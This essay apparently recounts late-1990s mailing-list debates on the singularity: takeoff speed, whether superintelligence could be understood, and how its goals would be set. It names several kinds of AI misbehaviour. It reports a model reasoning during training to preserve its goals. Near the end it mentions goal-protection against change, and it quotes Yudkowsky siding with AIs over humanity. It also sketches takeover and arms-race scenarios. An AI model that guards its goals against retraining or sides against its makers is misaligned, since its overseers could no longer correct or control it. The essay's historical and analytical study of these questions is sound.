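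### More's "Surge"

Max More doubted that a human-level AI would have any special talent for improving intelligence. He argued that humans already had that level of intelligence, and cognitive scientists had not managed to raise it. A fast AI might outthink one researcher, but a community of researchers could divide up the same work. Yudkowsky's answer was that a program can read and edit its own code, which a cognitive scientist cannot do with a brain.

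More also argued that even a superintelligence that appeared suddenly would need money and the cooperation of people and companies, and would mostly have to work at their pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise the way they worked. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", meaning that change would be very fast by historical standards but continuous.

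He made an exception if advanced nanotechnology and robotics came first. Much therefore depended on how soon a new mind could build things for itself. Yudkowsky wrote that he could not visualise nanotechnology but took Drexler's word that it would allow enormous computing power. Hanson complained that Drexler had strong private opinions about how soon nanotechnology would come and how fast things would then change, but had never, as far as Hanson knew, defended them in public.

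### Whether hardware sets the pace

Six months before the symposium, Hanson had argued with Moravec about a related question. Moravec had written a paper for the *Journal of Transhumanism* predicting that in the 2020s cheap machines would have enough computing power for human-level AI. He measured power in millions of instructions per second (MIPS) and put the human brain at 100 million MIPS. He thought AI had stood still for thirty years because researchers in 1990 typically had machines of about 1 MIPS, no faster than the supercomputers the field's pioneers used in 1960.

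Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, asked whether this meant that firing most AI researchers and giving the rest supercomputers would speed up progress. He also pointed out that Moravec's best examples, such as chess and speech recognition, were fields that many researchers had avoided because they needed so much computing. Other fields might lack knowledge rather than computing power.

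Moravec built a model of the question about firing people. In the model, a researcher costs $100,000 a year, and a 100-MIPS computer costs the same in the first year. The price of computing halves every year, and AI arrives when one researcher's machine reaches 100 million MIPS. Total spending on computers stays at $100 million a year, so with fewer researchers, each gets a bigger machine.

| Researchers | Computing for each, per year | Human-level AI |
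|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100,000 | Year 20 |
| 500 | $200,000 | Year 19 |
| 125 | $800,000 | Year 17 |
| 10 | $10 million | Year 14 |

Dismissing 99 percent of the researchers saves only six years, because a hundredfold increase in computing power equals fewer than seven annual doublings. Spending the saved salaries on computers would gain at most one more year. For the same reason, the model is not very sensitive to the estimate of the brain's computing power. Sandberg, commenting on the paper, counted the signals between groups of neurons and got 10 billion MIPS, an estimate that would delay AI by less than seven years.

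Moravec did not believe the bottom row of his own model, because he thought ten people could not do enough trial and error in fourteen years. Many discoveries depend on luck, he argued, and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". Hanson replied that the model was only a start and needed a production function, a formula for how many successful trials a given number of researchers get from a given amount of computing. He added that if extra workers never got in each other's way, the best plan would be to stop all research now and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

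The same formula was missing from the September debate. A seed AI adds a great deal of thinking to a fixed stock of computers. It could take off on its existing hardware if progress depends mostly on thinking, but it would soon have to wait for more machines if progress depends mostly on computing power for experiments.

### Vinge's ranking and Hanson's verdict

Vinge did not settle the matter. In his ranking of 15 September, he put a very hard takeoff from distributed computing at the top. He did not list a deliberately programmed seed AI separately, although he noted in the same message that AI carried a "high possibility of a hard takeoff". He agreed that amplifying human intelligence might be slow to develop, but thought it could become explosive afterwards.

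Hanson had hoped that Vinge would defend these opinions. On 11 September he wrote that if Vinge couldn't or wouldn't, he would be content with a consensus that Vinge "hasn't supported his vision with a coherent analysis". After the message of 15 September he gave up, writing "O.K. Uncle". He had decided that Vinge seemed to mean by "singularity" only that big changes would come with superhumans. On Hanson's reading, Vinge's opinions about how soon and how fast were not part of the concept, and Vinge was not willing to defend them.

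This fairly described Vinge's replies, which supported a fast transition mainly by analogy with evolution. But the best exchanges on speed came from people who ignored Hanson's restriction, and Hanson took up the doubling argument only after he had dropped the restriction.

### The dispute since 1998

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about the same question on a blog in late 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. Hanson's main example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team invented the computer mouse while building tools to help it build better tools. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s without becoming radically productive. Hanson thought that tools need thousands of small insights from a large community. Yudkowsky replied in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) with a new version of the doubling example, in which the researchers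 are uploads running on the chips they design. Their progress again becomes infinite in a finite time, though Yudkowsky himself called the scenario unrealistic. Hanson called the model "extremely stark" and objected that it left out factors that even the simplest standard growth models include.

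## Whether a superintelligence could be understood, and what it would want

Vinge had described "an opaque wall across the future", beyond which things were "completely unknowable". He thought people would understand superhuman minds about as well as goldfish understand people, because such minds could exchange thoughts at any bandwidth, copy and merge pieces of themselves, and let the self grow or shrink. He doubted that good and evil would still make sense to them, because he thought those ideas assumed separate minds joined by narrow channels such as speech.

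Bostrom pointed out that this was a very strong claim. It meant that nobody could know anything about the world after the singularity, which is much worse than knowing only a little. Anyone who believed it would have no reason to work for a good outcome, since they couldn't tell what their actions would lead to.

In July 1998 Clemmensen told the list that nobody could assign a probability to any physically possible action by a superintelligence. Hanson replied that this was clearly false if he meant it literally. Clemmensen had meant that he saw no reasonable way to defend any particular prediction. Hanson said that Clemmensen probably couldn't think of a way to calculate the temperature of a black hole either, but other people could.

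Michael Nielsen similarly argued in the symposium that a prediction doesn't have to be certain. Nobody knew before the 1996 US election that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence made it very likely. Nielsen thought physics and computer science already ruled out some futures, because even a superintelligence could not signal faster than light or copy an unknown quantum state. He admitted that these limits were not the most interesting ones, and he wasn't sure anyone could say much about future politics or economics.

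### Goldfish, insects and Turing machines

Hanson objected that the goldfish analogy ranks all minds on a single scale, with each unable to understand those much higher up. He argued that goldfish don't understand people because they can't think abstractly about anything, whereas humans have general language. Theories of logic and computation distinguish sharply between systems that can express almost any claim and systems that can express only a few, and people are already in the first group, along with a superintelligence. Hanson added that groups understand things no single member does. He expected the future to fade into "a fog of possibilities, as usual", and asked Vinge to rebuke fans who used the word "unknowable" to stop other people from thinking.

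Damien Sullivan went further, arguing that a broad-minded human could understand anything a superintelligence could do "given time and data". People can carry out any computation with enough paper and patience, so he thought a superintelligence would differ from us as a computer with more memory differs from one with less.

Yudkowsky called this "flat wrong" as mathematics. He imagined a process that no machine with fewer than a quintillion (10¹⁸) states could reproduce. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, or one for every ten thousand of those states. A person who simulated the process by hand would follow each step but never understand the whole process, just as silicon atoms don't understand the chip they are part of.

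Yudkowsky was right that simulating something is different from understanding it, but people often predict things they can't follow in detail. Anyone with a gauge can tell whether a car tyre needs air without tracking the molecules inside it. Yudkowsky partly accepted this. He thought humans would never understand the inner workings of a superintelligence, but he "might even bet" that the behaviour they saw would follow a few simple rules.

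Finney reached a similar conclusion by considering how insects deal with people, in a post he wrote in July and sent again for the symposium. He argued that insects probably have no understanding at all, so it is unfair to ask whether they understand people. They do have a built-in model of the world, and the right test is whether that model works on humans at its own level of detail, which it often does. A butterfly treats a person as a large animal to avoid, which is sometimes correct. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have thrived around people without predicting anything else about them. Humans might likewise foresee a few simple things about a superintelligence while missing nearly all of its thoughts.

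But Finney's examples are mostly survivors. Avoiding people doesn't protect a butterfly from a farmer who ploughs up its meadow. Natural selection also had a very long time to fit insects' instincts to large animals, while people would be meeting a superintelligence for the first time.

### What Vinge kept of the claim

Vinge told Hanson that he had no "killer argument" against the idea that a mind at the human level could understand higher ones in a general way. He offered reasons for his contrary intuition, but said several depended on assumptions about what superhumans would be like, especially comparisons with distributed computer systems. He was willing to defend the milder claim that progress would be "qualitatively less understandable" than before.

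Vinge had also come to find Hanson's view more plausible over the previous five or ten years. Most of what happens in a human mind is unconscious, and a superhuman mind might be the same on a much larger scale. Its conscious part might be no deeper than a person, but would draw on "extraordinarily good 'intuition'" from a vast society of lesser processes. Vinge found such a mind fairly easy to imagine. He agreed that people should speculate about superhumans, and said that doing so would be "a matter of life and death" in a soft takeoff.

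On the last day of the symposium, Vinge explained why he still preferred "singularity" to "horizon", which other subscribers had suggested. A horizon moves as the traveller moves, so the word implies that the same person arrives on the other side, and Vinge wasn't sure that anyone would. He compared the change to a four-cell embryo growing into a child, which contains the embryo in some sense but is hardly an improved version of it. This is a good reason to doubt that people would remain themselves, but it doesn't show that they couldn't predict what came next.

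### Bostrom's forecast from values

Bostrom thought the best way to predict a superintelligence was to ask what it would want. Because people would build it or become it, they could influence its values, and it could use its advanced technology to make the world fit those values. To know the future, one "only" had to know what the superintelligence's makers would care about.

Bostrom called his idea the track hypothesis. He supposed that the values influential people were likely to hold when the first superintelligence appeared would form a fairly short list. For each value, some state of the world would contain as much of it as possible, and once the superintelligence had that value, events would run towards that state as if on a track. Bostrom conceded that people might know the track and still not be able to picture the destination. If the value were pleasure, they might not be able to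 work out which arrangement of matter contained the most of it, or imagine how it would feel.

The hypothesis holds only if the superintelligence keeps the values it starts with. Bostrom was confident that it would. He thought it a mistake to expect any sufficiently intelligent being to revolt and choose a worthier purpose, since that tendency was at most a fact about human psychology. He saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose sole purpose was to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible, though he could not easily see what reason anyone would have for making one. He thought a superintelligence might also end up with values nobody intended, but only if its makers made "a serious mistake".

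Much depends on that last condition. Bostrom treated the park benches as a strange thing to choose and did not discuss how a programmer might get them by accident.

### Yudkowsky's case against giving an AI goals

Yudkowsky thought the makers should not choose the values at all. His argument has three premises:

1. Moral questions have true answers, which do not depend on what anyone happens to want.
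2. A superintelligence would be better than people at finding those answers.
3. Once it found them, it would act on them.

If all three hold, people can safely leave morality to the superintelligence, in the sense that it would do the right thing, which might not include keeping humans alive. Yudkowsky wrote that if the superintelligences exterminated someone, their reasons would be so compelling that the victim, once upgraded, would agree. He thought human survival depended on whether the superintelligences needed our atoms, whether they valued us, and whether they would upgrade us by force. If they needed the atoms and did not value us, "we're dead". He saw excellent arguments on both sides of each question and said the arguments changed every month.

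The second premise drew little objection, and Bostrom accepted something close to it. Yudkowsky was much less sure of the first. He wrote in his symposium comment that if morality was only a product of evolution, he "could be suicidally wrong". When Finney asked in December whether objective morality existed, Yudkowsky said the only honest answer was "I don't know".

He defended the third premise by arguing that reasoned goals are more stable than inserted ones. A seed AI rewrites itself many times, and any rewrite might drop a goal. The AI can work out a lost goal again if there were reasons behind it, but a goal that somebody simply inserted is gone for good. He gave an 85 percent chance that there was some point past which the reasoned goals were certain to win, at least in AIs that humans could design. He also pointed out that intelligent people have long replaced the goals evolution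 gave them with their own.

This shows at most that goals with reasons last longer than goals without them. A chain of reasons has to start somewhere, and an AI could have excellent reasons for every step of a plan whose final goal is to make park benches. Yudkowsky also needed the claim that reasoning alone can supply the final goal, which repeats the first premise.

#### The interim goal system

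An AI with no goals would presumably do nothing, so Yudkowsky designed an interim goal system to get it started. The AI begins with the thought that either some goals have real value or none do. Say it gives a probability *p* to the first possibility. If an action would be worth *V* in that case, and nothing is worth anything in the other, the action's expected worth is

*p* × *V* + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *pV*.

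When the AI compares two actions, *p* multiplies the value of both, so it doesn't change which is better unless it is exactly zero. Even an AI that thinks existence is almost certainly meaningless should therefore act as if it had a meaning. It doesn't know what the meaning is, but a more intelligent mind would be better at finding out and acting on it, so the AI pursues intelligence in the meantime.

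In *Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (1999), Dan Fabulich, a subscriber writing from Yale, objected to the first step. He argued that a goal can have value to one person and to nobody else. "My subjective goals are very real goals," he wrote, so an AI that considers only objective value or no value overlooks a third possibility. The later step also has a gap. More intelligence helps with most goals, but a powerful new mind might be the worst thing to add to the world if the right thing were to leave it alone.

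Yudkowsky had an engineering reason for his design as well as a philosophical one. He thought the meaning of a goal imposed by programmers would drift as the AI changed. "Serve humans" is no protection if "humans" can come to mean robots, or "serve" can come to mean exterminate. He claimed that in an interim goal system, such errors would make the chain of reasons collapse and the AI would stop, whereas an AI with imposed goals would carry on.

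During the symposium, Michael Lorrey suggested a single rule, that an AI should choose whatever best served its own long-term rational self-interest. Yudkowsky replied that this was "exactly wrong". He wanted no basic rules, "not even to serve the truth", and said the AI would "simply have to GUESS".

In *Comparative AI disasters*, written the following February, Yudkowsky (1999) compared two AIs with the same design except for their goals. Bostrom's has a fixed starting goal of maximizing joy, with no reasons attached, and Yudkowsky's has an interim goal system. They make nearly identical choices until each redesigns the part of itself that handles goals. Yudkowsky's AI can then restate its reasons in the new format, but Bostrom's may decide that the starting goal was an accident of the old format and leave it out.

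Yudkowsky had realised that same day that an AI might not need goals in the usual sense, and he admitted that he had been "flat wrong" to assume it would still have them long after becoming superintelligent. The difficulty in his example is real, because self-modification could destroy a goal unintentionally. But an AI that wants to maximize joy has a strong reason to check that its successor will want the same. Wanting to preserve the goal doesn't guarantee that it will survive, though it makes the AI less likely to simply forget it. Bostrom answered that intelligent behaviour meant "smart, purposeful action", so he did not see how a superintelligence could do without purposes.

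#### Allegiance to the singularity

Yudkowsky drew a personal conclusion from his argument, writing in the symposium that if it came down to "Us or Them", "I'm with Them." In January 1999, a subscriber suggested that a sane AI would threaten an insane humanity. "If it's really that bad," Yudkowsky replied, "I'm going to side with the AIs." But he told Bostrom in December that the ends did not justify the means for him, and that anyone short of superintelligence was still bound by the rules of social cooperation.

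Vinge felt "great emotional resonance" with Yudkowsky's comment and distrusted it for that reason. The comment called the singularity both good and practically inevitable. Vinge observed that many successful ideologies had made the same two claims whether or not the claims were true, though he added that sometimes they are.

### Whether intelligence changes a mind's purposes

Clemmensen had written that people might not be able to comprehend a superintelligence's motives, and he was simply hoping for benevolence. On 20 July, before the symposium began, Hanson asked him why he assumed "such a strong association between intelligence and motivations". Hanson thought a more intelligent creature would learn better tactics but keep much the same basic purposes.

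Hanson proposed two ways to predict those purposes. The first is to ask which motives selection favours. Creatures that spread through space will outnumber those that stay at home, and a wish to die will not last. The second is to look at which motives creatures inherit, since the descendants of today's minds will keep many of today's desires in new forms. Hanson accepted that intelligence might lead a creature to organise its conflicting preferences under a few simple principles. This was the closest he came to Yudkowsky's view, and it can explain why thoughtful people revise their goals without assuming that they are all converging on a moral truth.

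Hanson's reply is a strong objection to the third premise. His positive forecast is less reliable for a seed AI, because a program written from scratch inherits only what its programmer puts in, and selection needs a population. Clemmensen had argued in May that the first superintelligence might take over the world before there was a second. Its motives would then depend mostly on its makers, as Bostrom thought, or on their mistakes.

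### "What if we get it wrong?"

Bostrom and Yudkowsky argued about this in December. Yudkowsky had assumed that nobody yet knew what objective morality was. Bostrom replied that everyone on the list knew it was wrong to torture innocent people for a little fun. If people already know some moral truths, one of them might be that people alive now should have a chance to survive the singularity. Bostrom would have delayed it by a year if that greatly improved their chances.

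Yudkowsky would say only that there was at least a 90 percent probability that such torture was "not right", although he would "cheerfully shoot" the torturer. He thought delay was dangerous because humanity might destroy itself first. He also thought that if saving people was the moral thing to do, the superintelligences would see that for themselves. If they turned out not to be bound by morality, he wrote, "we have a REAL problem". He saw no way to find out except by trying.

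Bostrom pointed out that some very intelligent people are also very wicked. A superintelligence might recognise what is good and not care, so its makers should build in strong moral drives that put a high value on human survival.

Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer" and asked, "What if we get it wrong?" He imagined an AI whose definition of "human" was too rigid. It might keep people alive forever, forbid them to upload or even to relieve their boredom, and leave them screaming, which he considered worse than a quick death.

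Bostrom (1998) answered, "Then possibly we're fucked." He proposed that people first define a moral system that valued their survival and their gradual change into posthumans, then give the superintelligence a strong desire to live by it. He thought a superintelligence could work out how they had meant the system to apply, and he suggested a clause that would let humans and their descendants overrule other laws by democratic decision. He also thought there were enough resources in the universe to be generous to people who refused to upload. Yudkowsky had compared the singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that nobody could stop, and Bostrom wanted to climb aboard before it picked up speed and get into the driver's seat.

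Bostrom made the stronger argument about motivation, but his plan didn't explain how to carry out either step. A superintelligence might understand what its makers meant and still pursue what they had written into it. The second step therefore has to make it want what they meant, and Bostrom gave no method for that. The democratic clause doesn't solve the problem, because the AI must first want to obey it. Yudkowsky's screaming immortals were a good example of what could go wrong, though his own remedy relied on a moral truth he wasn't sure existed. Bostrom told him that he hoped to write a paper over the Christmas holiday on controlling a superintelligence.

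### Arms races and dominance

Competition could make a serious mistake more likely. In Vinge's story of two states racing through a hard takeoff, each needs only to believe that the first to reach superintelligence wins for good, even if neither wants anything terrible. Vinge wrote that such a race "might be a real extinction event". By contrast, he thought that a nuclear disaster or other use of weapons of mass destruction would probably have little effect on technical progress. The precautions Bostrom wanted take time, and either state would expect to lose the race if it paused for them.

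Sandberg asked when a technology would give its first owner practically unlimited power over everyone else. It would have to be impossible to stop with any other technology, including simple methods such as hiding and infiltration. The owner would need a large enough lead to prevent rivals from developing anything similar, the ability to detect their attempts, and a clear willingness to use its power, even if desperate groups might strike back irrationally. Nuclear weapons had not met these conditions, since the United States could not stop other countries from building them. Sandberg thought superintelligence probably wouldn't meet them either, because there would be earlier research, competing groups and prototypes.

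In May, Paul Hughes (1998), a subscriber, also doubted Fabulich's claim that people stood no chance of controlling far more intelligent machines. In *Hyper-AI's vs Transhumans*, he argued that the first human-level AIs would be few and would need better hardware as well as better software. He thought people with enhanced brains and fast networks might meanwhile work together well enough to keep pace, though he considered the question far from settled.

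Both arguments depend on the speed of takeoff. If superintelligence takes decades to develop, rivals have time to copy it and enhanced humans have time to adapt. If it takes days, a lead of a few weeks could be enough to meet all of Sandberg's conditions except the owner's willingness to use it. If the superintelligence has goals of its own, the owner no longer decides whether it is used.

### How the argument changed after 1998

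Yudkowsky soon began to treat benevolence as something to design. In *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (Yudkowsky, 2001), he told the Extropians that a small supplement to his design document had grown to more than twice the length of the rest. The published version, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), described the goals and mental architecture that a benevolent AI would need.

In December 2004 Yudkowsky told another mailing list, SL4, that he had been mistaken about "the inevitable benevolence of SIs" (superintelligences). He traced the error to his childhood, when his parents and others kept telling him that intelligence had nothing to do with morality or emotional maturity. He thought that was false of humans, and in defending himself against it he had gone wrong about AIs. He also gave up the idea that a superintelligence defies prediction, which he had held when intelligence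 was "a sacred mystery" to him. He now said he would not start a Friendly AI without a very strong, though possibly abstract, prediction of its effects. When a subscriber asked what AI was likely to do, he suggested that it would "turn the solar system into paperclips".

The paperclip example comes from Bostrom, who in 2003 described a superintelligence that converts first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. It repeats the idea of the park-bench maker but gives it a more believable origin, because Bostrom now explained that well-meaning programmers might produce such a machine by designing its goals wrongly. He later named the general principle the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. He also argued that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate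 goals, such as protecting their goals from change.

There is now some evidence of such reasoning in a real system. In October 2026 the safety lab Apollo Research reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, without prompting, about how its actions during training will shape future models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. This is much less than a superintelligence defending its final values, and the goals were apparently benign, but Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad ones.
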